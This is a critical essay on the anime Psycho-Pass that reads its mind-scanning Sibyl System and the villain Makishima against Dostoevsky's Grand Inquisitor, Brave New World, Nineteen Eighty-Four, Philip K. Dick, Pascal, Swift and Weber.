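# Psycho-Pass and the Dystopian Tradition of Benevolent Control: Orwell, Huxley, Swift and Pascal in Gen Urobuchi's Series

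## The Sibyl System and the two classic models of dystopia

*Psycho-Pass* is a Japanese animated television series about a country whose government measures its citizens' minds and acts on the readings before anyone commits a crime. The studio Production I.G made the first season, 22 episodes of 23 minutes each, and Fuji TV broadcast it from October 2012 to March 2013. Katsuyuki Motohiro and Naoyoshi Shiotani directed. Gen Urobuchi, already known for *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*, was the lead writer. The story opens in 2112, when a young woman named Akane Tsunemori joins the police as an inspector. One of the men under her command is Shinya Kogami, a former inspector who has lost most of his freedom. Both hunt Shogo Makishima, who helps other people commit murders, commits some himself, and wants to bring down the social order. The characters constantly quote books to each other. The Encyclopedia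 of Science Fiction's *Psycho-Pass* entry lists Orwell, Swift, Pascal, Plato, Weber and Foucault among the names dropped, and calls the series "perhaps overeager to prove its intellectual credentials".

### How Sibyl governs

The Sibyl System, the network that runs this Japan, presents itself as an impartial machine, and its declared aim is the utilitarian goal of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Siddiqui (2026), in *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass*, points out that it grew from a wish for stability and efficiency, while the world outside is at war. No conqueror forced it on the country, which now grows its own food, has almost no foreign relations and keeps armed drones along its borders.

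The Sibyl System uses scanners and drones all over the city to read the mental state of passers-by, without stopping them or asking permission. The result is the person's Psycho-Pass, which changes from moment to moment and has two parts. The Hue is a colour that shows stress, where clear is good and clouded is a warning. The Crime Coefficient is a number giving Sibyl's estimate of how likely the person is to commit a crime. The two tend to move together, as Sanchez (2018) explains in *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass*, and a clear Hue also brings better prospects in life. Because stress is contagious in this world, Sibyl also tracks an Area Stress Level, and drones in cute holographic costumes keep the public away from crime scenes.

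Sibyl also assesses each citizen's abilities and inclinations and assigns them a suitable job. Cervelli, in *Mindless happiness*, compares this arrangement to socialism because it eliminates competition and guarantees everyone work. Sibyl arranges love affairs and marriages too, so a citizen who accepts all of this never has to make a large decision.

Police officers carry a gun called a Dominator, which reads the target's Crime Coefficient and fires only if Sibyl permits it. At 99 or below, the trigger stays locked. From 100 to 299, the gun paralyses the target, whom the police take away unconscious for therapy and medication. From 300 upwards, it kills by making the body explode. A human being still has to pull the trigger, and this matters in the first episode, when a kidnapper traumatises his victim so badly that her own reading climbs to the lethal level. Kogami is ready to shoot her,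 as the rules require, but Akane paralyses him and talks to the woman until her number comes down. The woman had done nothing wrong, but a Dominator reads a person's state of mind at that instant, and terror can raise the number as surely as malice.

Anyone over the limit is a latent criminal, whether or not they have done anything. The policeman Shusei Kagari was labeled one at age five and spent most of his early life in isolation. Latent criminals live alone in cells, where the staff treat them with drugs and therapy but don't allow artistic work, which supposedly endangers their readings. Yayoi Kunizuka, a musician, could not play her guitar there. Kogami tells her that hardly anyone recovers enough to return to their old life, and Sanchez notes that the treatment can even make people worse. The one practical way out is to become an Enforcer, a latent criminal who hunts other criminals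 while an inspector stands by with a Dominator. Kogami became an Enforcer after Makishima's crimes led to a colleague's death and the shock raised Kogami's own number.

To judge this system, people would need something to compare it with, but the government has banned the study of history. What remains is online, and Sibyl has edited it.

### The secret

Makishima is criminally asymptomatic, meaning his reading stays clear even while he commits a crime. In episode 11 he holds Akane's friend Yuki captive in front of her, and Akane's Dominator will not fire because he is healthy by Sibyl's measure. He gives Akane an old-fashioned rifle and invites her to use it instead. She cannot bring herself to kill him, and he kills Yuki.

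In episode 17, with Makishima in custody, Sibyl offers him a job instead of treating him as an enemy. Sibyl, supposedly a machine, is a network of human brains from people like him, whom the scans could not judge. The stated justification is that minds so far outside the norm make up for weaknesses in the system. Makishima declines, saying that he would rather play the game than umpire it, and escapes. Akane later learns the truth and has to go on serving a government she thinks badly flawed, because she finds Makishima's methods worse. Sibyl still wants Makishima alive, but Kogami kills him.

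Sibyl is a committee of brains, so it presumably wants something, whereas there would be little point in asking what a calculating machine wanted. It also lies to the public about what it is. Older books discuss such rulers at length.

### Happiness in exchange for freedom

Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Grand Inquisitor* (1880) is a chapter of his last novel, *The Brothers Karamazov*, though publishers often print it alone. Ivan tells his brother Alyosha about a poem he has made up. In it, Christ returns to earth in sixteenth-century Seville, the day after the Inquisition has burnt almost a hundred heretics. He raises a dead child in front of the cathedral. The Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal of nearly ninety, orders his guards to seize Christ and comes to the cell that night to explain why his return hinders the Church's work.

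The Inquisitor explains himself through the three temptations in the wilderness. The devil asked Christ to turn stones into bread, to throw himself from the temple so that angels would catch him, and to take power over the kingdoms of the world. Christ refused because he wanted people to follow him freely. The Inquisitor calls this a failure of love. He thinks that perhaps a few thousand strong souls can live with that much freedom, but millions cannot, because "man prefers peace, and even death, to freedom of choice" between good and evil. He says the Church has therefore corrected Christ's work. It feeds people, gives them "miracle, mystery and authority", settles their questions of conscience and even allows them to sin. Its rulers give up their own happiness to do this. He says there will be thousands of millions of happy infants and a hundred thousand unhappy guardians, who know that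 nothing waits beyond the grave and keep it to themselves.

Alyosha does not believe in this noble sufferer. He says such men want power and money, and the rest is fantasy. Ivan replies that one sincere man leading such a movement would be enough to make it a tragedy. They do not settle the question. In the poem, the prisoner answers only with a kiss, and the old man lets him go but does not change his mind.

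In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the World State carries out the Inquisitor's programme with factories and drugs. It grows its citizens in bottles and sorts them before birth into castes, from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons, who do the menial work. Recorded voices repeat slogans to sleeping children until the slogans seem obviously true. Citizens who still feel unhappy can take soma, a drug that provides a holiday from reality without a headache afterwards. Schools teach no history, and Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, dismisses the past, including *King Lear* and Pascal's *Thoughts*. The state first tried violence, machine-gunning eight hundred people at Golders Green who wanted a simpler life and gassing two thousand "culture fans" at the British Museum. The Controllers then concluded that "force was no good" and turned to slower methods.

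Mond defends all this when the police bring him John, known as the Savage, who grew up outside the World State reading Shakespeare and has just thrown a crowd's soma ration out of a window. Mond is a strong advocate because he concedes so much. He has read the forbidden books and agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that let an audience feel what the actors feel. But he argues in this chapter of *Brave New World* that tragedy needs unstable lives, and that people have to choose between high art and happiness. Science also threatens stability, so the state tightly restricts it. Mond was once a physicist, and he gave up his own research to look after other people's happiness, which he calls "a hard master".

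He cites two experiments as evidence. The Controllers once cleared Cyprus and settled it with twenty-two thousand Alphas, who had good land and machinery and no one to govern them. None of them wanted the low-grade work. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and when nineteen thousand were dead, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. In Ireland, the state tried a four-hour working day, but the extra leisure led to unrest and people took more soma.

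These experiments prove less than Mond thinks. The state had bred and trained those Alphas for senior posts in a society with Epsilons beneath them, so their failure without Epsilons is little evidence of how unconditioned people would behave. Mond's claim that the lower castes like their lives has the same problem. They do like them, but he had them made that way, so their contentment cannot count as consent. John gives a less technical reply, that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John agrees.

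### Power without an excuse

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling Party makes no such defence. It governs through telescreens, which watch and listen inside its members' homes, and through a police force that looks for disloyal thoughts. Winston Smith, whose job is to rewrite old newspapers so that the Party appears always to have been right, starts a secret diary and then a love affair. He confides in O'Brien, a senior official he takes for a fellow rebel, but O'Brien is loyal to the Party and later tortures him.

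During the torture, O'Brien asks Winston why the Party wants power. Winston gives the answer he thinks O'Brien wants, that the Party rules for the good of the majority, which is more or less the Grand Inquisitor's answer. O'Brien gives him an electric shock. "The Party seeks power entirely for its own sake," he says, and the good of others does not interest it. He thinks the Nazis and the Russian Communists came close in their methods but were cowards about their motives. They pretended, or perhaps believed, that they had taken power reluctantly and for a short time, with a paradise just around the corner. Alyosha suspected the Inquisitor of wanting power for its own sake, a motive O'Brien proudly admits.

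O'Brien says the world the Party is making is the opposite of the "stupid hedonistic Utopias" imagined by earlier reformers, and that it will progress towards more pain. He also tells Winston that the Party does not care what he did, because "the thought is all we care about". Sibyl's treatment of latent criminals seems similar, since it judges them by their mental state even if they have committed no crime.

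Huxley read the novel within months. He had briefly taught French at Eton in 1917, where Orwell, then called Eric Blair, was one of his pupils. On 21 October 1949 he wrote from California to thank Orwell for a copy. Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world* reprints the whole letter. Huxley praised the book but doubted that "the policy of the boot-on-the-face can go on indefinitely", since it takes so much effort, and he expected real oligarchies to move towards a system like the one in *Brave New World*. He thought the world had refused to take hypnotism seriously for a century and a half, partly because nineteenth-century philosophers and scientists were unwilling to study it, which left politicians and policemen with nothing to apply. He also blamed Freud, who he said was bad at hypnosis and disparaged it, for delaying its general use in psychiatry by at least forty years. But barbiturates,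 he wrote, now made even stubborn subjects suggestible, and he expected rulers to find within a generation that infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs were "more efficient, as instruments of government, than clubs and prisons".

Huxley's prediction about hypnosis has dated badly. His broader argument, that contentment controls people more efficiently than terror, has lasted much better, though it assumes a ruler who wants obedience for the least effort. O'Brien tells Winston that obedience is not enough, because a man who obeys cheerfully may only be doing what he would have done anyway, and suffering is the proof that someone else's will is in charge. A Party that thinks like this has no reason to use less violence. Huxley's answer in the letter is that a lust for power can be "just as completely satisfied" when people love their servitude. This is odd coming from him, because it gives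 the rulers of a *Brave New World* O'Brien's motive, whereas Mond, in the novel, seems to mean what he says about happiness.

### Three questions to put to a ruler

A ruler's motive therefore does not determine the method, since a ruler who loves power may govern through pleasure and one who sincerely wants people to be happy may burn them. The labels "Orwellian" and "Huxleyan" usually do not distinguish between the two, so it is better to examine Sibyl's motive and method separately.

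Benevolent control is rule that takes away people's choices on the grounds that this will keep them safe or happy. The Inquisitor and Mond both practise it. A ruler's stated motive is more credible when the ruler has nothing to gain by lying. Mond explains himself in private to men already in his power, and O'Brien explains himself to a man strapped down. Sibyl's words to the few who know its secret should therefore carry more weight than its public reputation.

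Orwellian coercion keeps people obedient through surveillance, fear and punishment, while Huxleyan contentment uses comfort and conditioning so that they do not want to resist. A rough test is whether people would still obey if the punishments stopped. Most citizens of Huxley's World State would go to work as usual, but Winston would immediately return to his diary. Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, the oldest of these rulers, combines both methods. He promises his flock songs and innocent dances, but also says that they will tremble before his anger.

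Mond sends people who do not fit to islands, where they can live among the most interesting men and women in the world. He calls this a reward, but supposes he would have to use the lethal chamber if there were no islands. O'Brien wants to convert the Party's enemies, so the Party makes them believe in it before eventually killing them. The Inquisitor talks about love far more than either man, yet he had burnt almost a hundred people the day before his speech and expected the happy crowd to help with the next burning.

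## Makishima compares his city with Orwell, Gibson and Dick

In episode 15, which Fuji TV broadcast at the end of January 2013, Makishima discusses novels with Choe Gu-sung, a hacker and the nearest thing he has to a friend, as they prepare to attack Sibyl. They have handed out helmets that copy the Psycho-Pass of whoever is nearby, so the scanners find nothing wrong with the wearer. People with grudges use them to rob and kill in the open. Frightened citizens hit back just as viciously, and the riots draw the police away from Nona Tower, where the two men expect to find Sibyl's central computer.

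Makishima and Choe agree that they are ordinary people and that the city is strange. To Makishima, it feels like a parody of some novel he once read. Choe suggests William Gibson, whom he likes, but Makishima prefers Philip K. Dick. He says their city is less controlling than the society George Orwell described and less wild than Gibson's. Choe has never read Dick, so Makishima recommends *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* Choe remembers it as the source of an old film (*Blade Runner*, though he doesn't name it) and offers to download a copy, but Makishima tells him to buy it on paper.

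Makishima spends one sentence on his reasons, and a viewer who wants the rest of the argument has to know the books.

### Less controlling than Orwell

The Party in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would never have allowed this conversation. Winston Smith risks his life by keeping a diary, while Makishima owns a copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and carries it around. *Totalitarian Algorithms and Algorithmic Totalitarianism in George Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four* (Hamrouni, 2024) identifies his copy as the first edition and calls it the only book physically present in the series. That can't be right, since *The Literary Secrets of Psycho-Pass* (Ekens, 2015) describes Kogami reading Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* and Makishima reading the Bible before their last fight. So at least some people in this Japan own books. They can also gossip online and dress up as cartoon characters in virtual worlds,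 and nobody makes them cheer for Sibyl.

Makishima is a poor judge of how controlling Sibyl is, though, because it has never controlled him. He can pass any scanner, whatever his mood. Ekens, who considers everyone else, puts the series much closer to Orwell. She argues that citizens are "perpetually on trial" because Sibyl may check their Crime Coefficients at any moment. Her joke list of things that raise the number includes reading books, sleeping too little and sleeping too much. A citizen with those worries might not find the city much freer than Winston's.

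### Less wild than Gibson

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) popularised cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction in which people have advanced computers but live badly. Its hero, Case, is a hacker in Chiba, near Tokyo, who stole from his employers. They punished him by damaging his nervous system so that he could no longer connect his mind to cyberspace. A stranger called Armitage pays a black-market clinic to repair him, has it plant sacs of poison in his blood vessels to keep him loyal, and sends him on a series of break-ins. Armitage is working for Wintermute, an artificial intelligence that wants to escape the legal limits on its growth and merge with its twin. Governments hardly matter in this world, and companies and criminals do whatever they can afford to do.

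Very little of that could happen under Sibyl. Case is taking drugs and half trying to get himself killed when the book opens, and he would have set off the first scanner he passed. The two worlds also differ in whether machines can read minds. When Case asks Wintermute whether it can read his, it replies that "minds aren't read" and that having access to someone's memory is a different matter. Sibyl's government rests on the opposite assumption, that a street scanner can measure a person's mental state.

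The series still contains traces of Gibson. Choe is more or less a Gibson hero in a country where he doesn't belong. In episode 3 a murderer uses a disc labelled "Johnny Mnemonic", as the fan wiki TV Tropes' *Shout Out / Psycho-Pass* points out. This is the title of a Gibson story about a courier who carries other people's data in his head and can't read it. Ekens says Makishima named the program, though Choe seems at least as likely. She also traces the virtual community in one of the early cases to Gibson, who depicted the inside of a computer as a place people could move around in.

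A contrast drawn by the director, Naoyoshi Shiotani, supports Makishima here. In Osmond (2016), *Naoyoshi Shiotani Interview*, he compares the series with *Ghost in the Shell*, an earlier Production I.G hit heavily influenced by Gibson. He says *Ghost in the Shell* has virtual realities and digital spaces, whereas in *Psycho-Pass* people and technology meet physically, with gory results.

### Dick and the test for humanity

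Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956) is the obvious comparison. Three mutants who can see the future sit wired to machines that turn their babbling into the names of future murderers. Under a system called Precrime, the police arrest people on this evidence, and murder has almost disappeared. Then John Anderton, who founded Precrime, finds a card predicting that he will kill Kaplan, a retired general he has never met. Anderton runs, and learns that Kaplan wants to discredit Precrime so that the army can take over its work. He also learns that the mutants disagreed, because reading the first prediction gave him the chance to behave differently. He shoots Kaplan to save Precrime and goes into exile.

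The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls Dick "clearly a major influence", citing "The Minority Report". But Precrime predicts a particular murder with a particular victim, and Anderton can read the prediction and change his mind. Sibyl doesn't predict a specific crime, so a latent criminal can't prove it wrong by not committing one. Anderton ends up more like Akane than Makishima, since he and Akane both protect systems whose faults they know. In hindsight, the human beings attached to Dick's machines look like a hint about what Sibyl is made of, which the series reveals two episodes later. Some viewers had already guessed, mostly from Choe's remark that Sibyl processes more data than the technology of the time should allow.

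Makishima, however, recommends *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), which takes place after a nuclear war that has killed most of the animals. Rick Deckard hunts androids that have escaped from Mars and are passing for human in San Francisco. He identifies them with the Voigt-Kampff test, in which he describes situations, mostly of animals suffering, and measures the subject's blushing and tiny eye movements. An android reacts slightly later than a human, whose reaction is immediate and involuntary. If Deckard finds no empathy, he kills the subject. Empathy is also the basis of the main religion, Mercerism. Strange Horizons explains that its followers use an "empathy box" to become an old man forever climbing a mountain, and they feel the rocks that hit him.

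The test can go wrong in both directions. Deckard's superiors know that a few psychiatric patients with flattened emotions would fail it and be killed before anyone noticed the mistake. The bounty hunter Phil Resch enjoys killing so much that Deckard suspects him of being an android, but he turns out to be human. Sibyl makes both mistakes. It nearly has the kidnapped woman in the first episode killed for being terrified, and it finds Makishima healthy while he cuts Yuki's throat.

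Dick's androids have to pass a test to stay alive, while Makishima always passes Sibyl's and gains only impunity. The blog Otaku Journalist describes him as both frustrated and freed by Sibyl's inability to recognise him as a normal human being. The Encyclopedia notes that Kogami wonders whether Makishima's whole campaign comes from a sense of rejection. Everyone else's reading changes with what they feel and do, but his never moves, so to Sibyl he might as well be doing nothing. This may be why he is so keen to call himself ordinary.

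Makishima judges people by whether they exercise their own will. In episode 11 he asks whether people who live by Sibyl's oracle without consulting their own wills "really hold any value", in Hamrouni's transcription, and he tests Akane by giving her an old-fashioned gun. In the novel he recommends to Choe, empathy is the mark of a human being, and Deckard tests for it. Makishima would do badly on that test, since he kills Akane's friend to make a point about free will, but neither he nor Choe mentions this.

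Otaku Journalist takes *Do Androids* to be the book that the city parodies. "Parody" fits because people test suspected machines in Dick's novel, whereas in Makishima's city what everyone believes to be a machine tests people. Deckard and his wife also own a mood organ, on which they dial the feelings they want to have, and it would appeal to citizens anxious about their Hue.

### The makers' own answer

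Urobuchi had Dick in mind from early on. Nakamura (2017), in *Emancipation in postmodernity*, reports that Urobuchi wanted to create Dick's world in anime, citing a 2012 article and a 2013 publication by the production committee. Shiotani gave Osmond a broader list of influences, which included *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Minority Report* and *Gattaca*, a 1997 film about a society that assigns careers by DNA. He called the series "the accumulation of things that we love". Hamrouni reports that Shiotani has elsewhere also named *Blade Runner* and *Brazil*, so much of Dick's influence on him probably came through films.

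Makishima's verdict therefore matches Urobuchi's plan, so it is weaker evidence about the city. The blog Lost in Anime, reviewing the episode that week, called the comparison "a wink at the audience" and credited Makishima with the right answer. The reviewer wondered whether Urobuchi had heard people complain that the series was unoriginal. If Urobuchi was already talking about Dick in 2012, the scene probably reflects the original plan more than a response to those complaints.

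Urobuchi may not have written the line. A reader in the forum thread for Anime News Network's *The Literary Secrets of Psycho-Pass* summarised an interview with him and his co-writer, Makoto Fukami. According to that summary, Urobuchi plotted each episode, Fukami wrote the script, and Urobuchi then added the final touches.

### Paper books and a madeleine

Makishima tells Choe that e-books are insipid. He uses reading to check on himself. If he can't absorb a book, he asks what is getting in the way, and if he absorbs one easily when he is feeling low, he asks why. The feel of the paper and the turning of the pages are part of the process. Other citizens can look up their Hue, but his is always clear, so he needs another way to check his state of mind.

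Random Curiosity's *The Town Where Sulphur Falls*, another review from the time, describes Makishima as a traditionalist and a romantic who imagines himself as the hero of the story. Makishima does not make the practical argument for paper, which is that Sibyl edits the history available online but can't alter a 1949 printing on somebody's shelf. Winston's job in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is to make sure no such record survives.

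Sibyl's Japan can keep people from reading without burning books, by removing most of their reasons to read. Ekens points out that inspectors' training included criminology until a few years before the story begins, but had dropped it by Akane's time. The Enforcer Tomomi Masaoka is old enough to have learned history at school, and nobody else knows much about it. Most of the serious readers in the series are actual or latent criminals, who read to find out whether people have ever lived differently.

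During the conversation Makishima dips a madeleine in his tea, as the narrator does in *Swann's Way* (1913), the first volume of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. The taste brings back a childhood the narrator had tried and failed to remember. Hamrouni takes Makishima to be reminiscing about life before Sibyl, and notes that the tea and cake look authentic in a series where food usually looks artificial. But Makishima's line about a world where people do everyday things in an everyday way ends "I just like things like that", which expresses a preference rather than a memory, so he may be homesick for something he has only read about. Kogami, who shot Makishima, later takes up *Swann's Way* himself and has a copy in the last episode.

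Choe then says that, as a foreigner, he ought to be grateful just to live in the country. Makishima replies that he was born and raised in this town, and that for him the problem is pressing. Random Curiosity describes this attachment as Makishima's weakness. Lost in Anime interprets the exchange as Urobuchi's criticism of present-day Japan, a very safe country whose people may not ask enough of their leaders. That is an inference from two lines of dialogue, though it would explain why the script contrasts Choe, as a foreigner, with Makishima.

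### The charge of name-dropping

The Encyclopedia's complaint that the series is overeager to show its learning is common. Hamrouni counts around fifty books that the characters mention, discuss or allude to. On the Anime News Network forum, one viewer asked for "more own substance and less quotes", and another said that Urobuchi had no idea what subtlety was. A third replied that the books foreshadowed events and fitted the story very well.

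The charge is fair for some of the props. Nothing in episode 3 would change if the murderer's disc were blank, and a viewer who has never heard of Proust would see only a man eating a cake. The conversation about Dick would be harder to cut, because Makishima uses it to say what kind of dystopia he thinks he lives in. He rejects the Orwellian label that many viewers would apply first. He also draws attention to a test that misclassifies human beings, shortly before Sibyl offers to make him one of its judges. Ekens gives Orwell and Gibson an entry each in her article but leaves out Dick, which is odd because Makishima picks Dick over both.

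Still, the scene is hard to follow for viewers who don't know these writers. Random Curiosity's reviewer discussed it carefully and at length, but admitted to having read no Dick and to never having heard of Gibson before the series. The review concludes that Makishima prefers Dick because Dick's characters win small victories and Orwell's lose. This fairly describes how *Nineteen Eighty-Four* ends, but Makishima's stated reason is how tightly each society controls people. Japanese viewers may have found the comparison easier, since Otaku Journalist says Dick's books have been bestsellers in Japan since the 1970s. One commenter on Random Curiosity's review pointed out that the initials of Gibson, Orwell and Dick spell "GOD".

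## Swift, Pascal, Weber and Foucault on who may rule and how

In episode 16, Makishima and Choe carry out the attack they were preparing over tea. Choe heads for the basement of Nona Tower to find Sibyl, while Makishima climbs to the top as a decoy. Kogami realizes Makishima is a decoy but follows him anyway. The two fight hand to hand, quoting philosophers at each other.

### Pascal and a gun that contains the verdict

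Makishima's line comes from the *Pensées*, the notes that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal left for a defence of Christianity and that his friends published in 1670. (The fragment is number 103 in Louis Lafuma's edition and 298 in Léon Brunschvicg's.) Anime Quotes' *The Best Quotes from Psycho-Pass* has him say that justice is subject to dispute, while might is easily recognised and not disputed, "so we cannot give might to justice". Kogami answers that he is on his guard against people who quote Pascal, a habit he calls "elementary hygiene". Makishima recognises that this is also a quotation, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Gates of Judgment*, Makishima replies that he would have said the same words if Kogami had quoted Pascal. Kogami says that isn't his problem and that he will kill Makishima right there.

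It is a good joke about the series' habit of quoting, but it also lets Kogami avoid the argument. Lost in Anime printed Pascal's whole fragment in English that week. Pascal begins by saying that it is right to obey what is just and necessary to obey what is strongest. Justice without force is helpless because there are always offenders, and force without justice is tyranny. A society therefore has to combine them, either by giving force to what is just or by calling whatever has force just. Pascal thinks people have only ever managed the second, and he concludes that "we have made what is strong just". People can argue forever about what is just, but anyone can see who is strongest, and nobody can overrule the strong when they declare themselves just.

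Makishima stops before this conclusion, as Lost in Anime noticed, but events in the basement supply it. The Enforcer Kagari finds Choe filming Sibyl's core, and Joshu Kasei, the chief of police, arrives behind them with a Dominator. She kills Choe and aims at Kagari. The gun selects its paralysing mode, so by Sibyl's measure Kagari should live. Kasei, whose damaged skin now reveals that she is a robot, forces the gun into its most destructive setting and kills him. Kagari's colleagues spend the next episode looking for him.

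In an ordinary court, people argue about guilt before anyone uses force, and different officials judge and punish. A Dominator judges and punishes in a second, with no hearing. Sibyl could argue that it has done what Pascal thought impossible, by turning justice into a number that nobody can dispute and backing that number with force. This would answer Pascal if the number measured guilt, but it measures only a state of mind, and Kasei kills Kagari regardless of his reading.

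Alam, in an essay for the Amsterdam arts centre Mediamatic, connects Kasei's power to override the gun with the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's state of exception, in which a government suspends its own law to preserve it. In the last episode, Akane persuades Sibyl to let her override the Dominator's decision and spare Kogami's life. Although she uses the power for mercy and Kasei uses it for murder, the gun's verdict is not much of a measurement if the chief can raise it and an inspector can negotiate it down.

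Pascal was no rebel, and other notes in the *Pensées* fit Sibyl's position better than Makishima's. He writes that people obey laws only because they think them just, so it is dangerous to tell them otherwise. He wants rulers to hide how their authority began, and he calls peace the sovereign good. Sibyl has done more or less what he recommends. Choe agrees with Pascal about the danger, since he thinks he can bring Sibyl down without destroying the core, just by showing the public what Sibyl is.

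Makishima's own conduct weakens his case. His Crime Coefficient reads 24.7 when Kogami first measures it and then falls to zero, so the Dominator is useless and Makishima, who has just been complaining about might, wins because he is stronger. Akane then knocks him out from behind with a helmet. Kogami tells her to kill him, but she arrests him, which Lost in Anime found anticlimactic. She is trying to put force behind a law, which Pascal thought impossible. But the law belongs to Sibyl, so by arresting Makishima she delivers him to Sibyl.

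### Swift's doctor and the job offer

In episode 17, Makishima wakes on a transport aircraft beside Kasei, who introduces herself as Kozaburo Toma, a murderer who preserved his victims' bodies as exhibits and then disappeared. Toma's brain is now part of Sibyl, whose members take turns using Kasei's body. Angry Anime Bitches' *When it comes to our name we are famous* (2013) puts their number at 247. Kasei explains that without human brains Sibyl could measure only vague stress levels, and that people outside the normal range are well placed to judge everyone inside it. She promises Makishima that he would keep his independence. The offer of power, safety and a few hundred peers is tempting for a man who has never met anyone like himself.

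Makishima compares it to an operation in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). In the sixth chapter of Part III, Gulliver visits the Academy of Lagado, where inventors work on useless projects, and meets a doctor with a cure for party conflict. The doctor would take a hundred leaders from each party and pair them by the size of their heads. Surgeons would saw off the back of each head, dividing the brain equally, and swap the pieces within each pair. The two halves could then "debate the matter between themselves within the space of one skull" and would soon agree. The doctor considers differences in the quality of the brains a trifle.

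Swift mocks the Whig and Tory leaders of his England for quarrelling so stupidly that half of one brain would do as well as half of another. He also mocks the doctor for treating political disagreement as a medical complaint. The chapter is ironic about Gulliver too, who calls some of the professors mad because they want kings to choose ministers for their wisdom and to give jobs to people qualified to do them. Sibyl claims to have carried out that last proposal for the whole population.

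The comparison fits the job offer better than it fits the committee. Sibyl wants to join its most dangerous opponent's brain to the ones he is fighting, in the hope that they will get along. But Swift's doctor joins people who disagree, while Sibyl's recruits are alike in the way that matters most to the citizens. None of their readings ever clouded, so none of them knows what it is like to fear a scanner. Swift's patients would also return to politics and ordinary life afterwards, whereas Toma has only his brain and the shared use of a robot body.

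Angry Anime Bitches doubts the promise of independence. If the promise is true and Toma is still himself, a serial killer with his old opinions is running the police. If the brains blend instead, Makishima would be agreeing to give up his separate self.

The same chapter has a closer match for Sibyl, which Makishima doesn't mention. Another professor has written instructions for detecting conspiracies, in which he advises statesmen to find out what suspects eat and which side they sleep on, and above all to inspect their excrement. He has experimented on himself, and reports that his own turns green when he considers murdering the king, but looks quite different when he thinks only of starting a rebellion or burning down the capital. Swift thought it obvious that such a test would mostly reveal the credulity of the people using it. Scholars usually connect the passage with Francis Atterbury,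 a bishop whom Parliament banished in 1723 largely on the evidence of deciphered letters. It also describes the Hue fairly well, since the Hue is a colour that officials read to find out what someone might do.

Lost in Anime reports that Kasei complains about how hard it was to find a copy of *Gulliver's Travels*. The complaint is ironic because the government she represents discourages so much reading.

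Makishima turns the offer down because he would rather be a player in the game of life than its umpire. He doesn't object that Sibyl is unjust. Angry Anime Bitches suggests that a man who enjoys interfering with the world would find sitting and watching dull, or even insulting. His answer is partly false, because he has been playing a game in which the umpire can't penalise him. But he does want an opponent who could beat him. Siddiqui points out that he is willing to die at the hands of someone who acts from free will, and umpires run no such risk. He then tears Kasei's body apart, escapes, and calls Kogami to hint that Sibyl isn't worth protecting.

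Aparisi-França (2020), in *No Rest for the Wicked*, thinks Sibyl was right to want Makishima because they are "one and the same". Both use other people to commit their violence and leave them with the guilt. She also notices that Sibyl's offer to him is inconsistent, since it judges ordinary people by what they might do wrong but killers like him by what their brains might contribute. Her comparison is mostly persuasive, though her claim that he never gets his hands dirty in public is hard to reconcile with episode 11, where he cuts Yuki's throat in front of a police inspector.

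The second season, which had a different lead writer, comes even closer to Swift's operation. Its villain, Kirito Kamui, was the only survivor of a plane crash. Surgeons rebuilt him with parts of the 184 dead passengers and sewed pieces of seven people's brains into his own. Scanners don't register him because Sibyl can't judge a person who is several people, and for the same reason it has never been able to judge itself. Kamui forces it to do so by getting a Dominator pointed at its brains. Sibyl then agrees to discard the members who would raise its own Crime Coefficient, so the differences between brains matter here, unlike in Swift's proposal.

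### Weber's official

By episode 19, Kogami has left the police to hunt Makishima alone. He visits Joji Saiga, a former professor of clinical psychology who moved to the mountains when Sibyl abolished the universities. They conclude that Makishima may attack the food supply to force Japan to open its borders. Saiga asks Kogami to imagine Makishima at the table with them, then quotes the German sociologist Max Weber and describes Sibyl as the perfect bureaucrat, which controls society through its command of knowledge.

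In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, Weber examined why people accept a ruler as legitimate. They may obey out of tradition, because a leader seems extraordinary, or because they accept a set of legal rules. Bureaucracy is the purest form of legal rule. Its officials get their posts through training, keep written files, answer to a superior and treat everyone the same way, without anger or favour. Weber thought it as superior to older kinds of administration as a machine is to handwork. He called it domination through knowledge and feared what it would do to freedom.

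Siddiqui agrees with Saiga and calls Sibyl a perfect form of Weber's model. Sibyl fits the model on the surface, since it has no friends to favour and assigns every post by aptitude. It also has a near monopoly on knowledge, partly because it got rid of professors like Saiga.

Sibyl resembles Weber's bureaucracy much less once the viewer knows about the brains, which Saiga and Kogami don't know about. Weber's official has feelings and sets them aside at work because the rules require it. Sibyl gets its impartiality by recruiting people who, on the theory Alam describes, lack empathy. A bureaucracy also lets people look up the rule an official applied and complain if he got it wrong. A latent criminal can't do this because the rule is a secret judgement by strangers. Shortly after overriding a Dominator to kill a witness, Kasei boasts in episode 17 that Japan is the only nation on earth ruled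 by law.

Weber would have been less surprised by this than Saiga. He held that the top of a bureaucracy is never purely bureaucratic, because officials carry out purposes that someone else sets, and the apparatus will work for whoever gains control of it. Saiga's description fits the scanners, the career tests and most of the police, but not the committee that gives them their orders.

### The worst panopticon

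Kogami imagines Makishima replying that Sibyl is the worst panopticon. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Transparent Shadow* lists Makishima in the episode's cast as "hallucination only", and TV Tropes correctly credits the guess to Kogami, who thinks Makishima would answer Weber with Michel Foucault or Jeremy Bentham. Aparisi-França accuses Makishima of hypocrisy for quoting Foucault without admitting to his own killings, but the quotation is Kogami's idea of what he would say. The guess is probably a good one, since Kogami, according to Lost in Anime, also expects him to quote Swift, and Makishima had already done so on the aircraft, where Kogami couldn't hear him.

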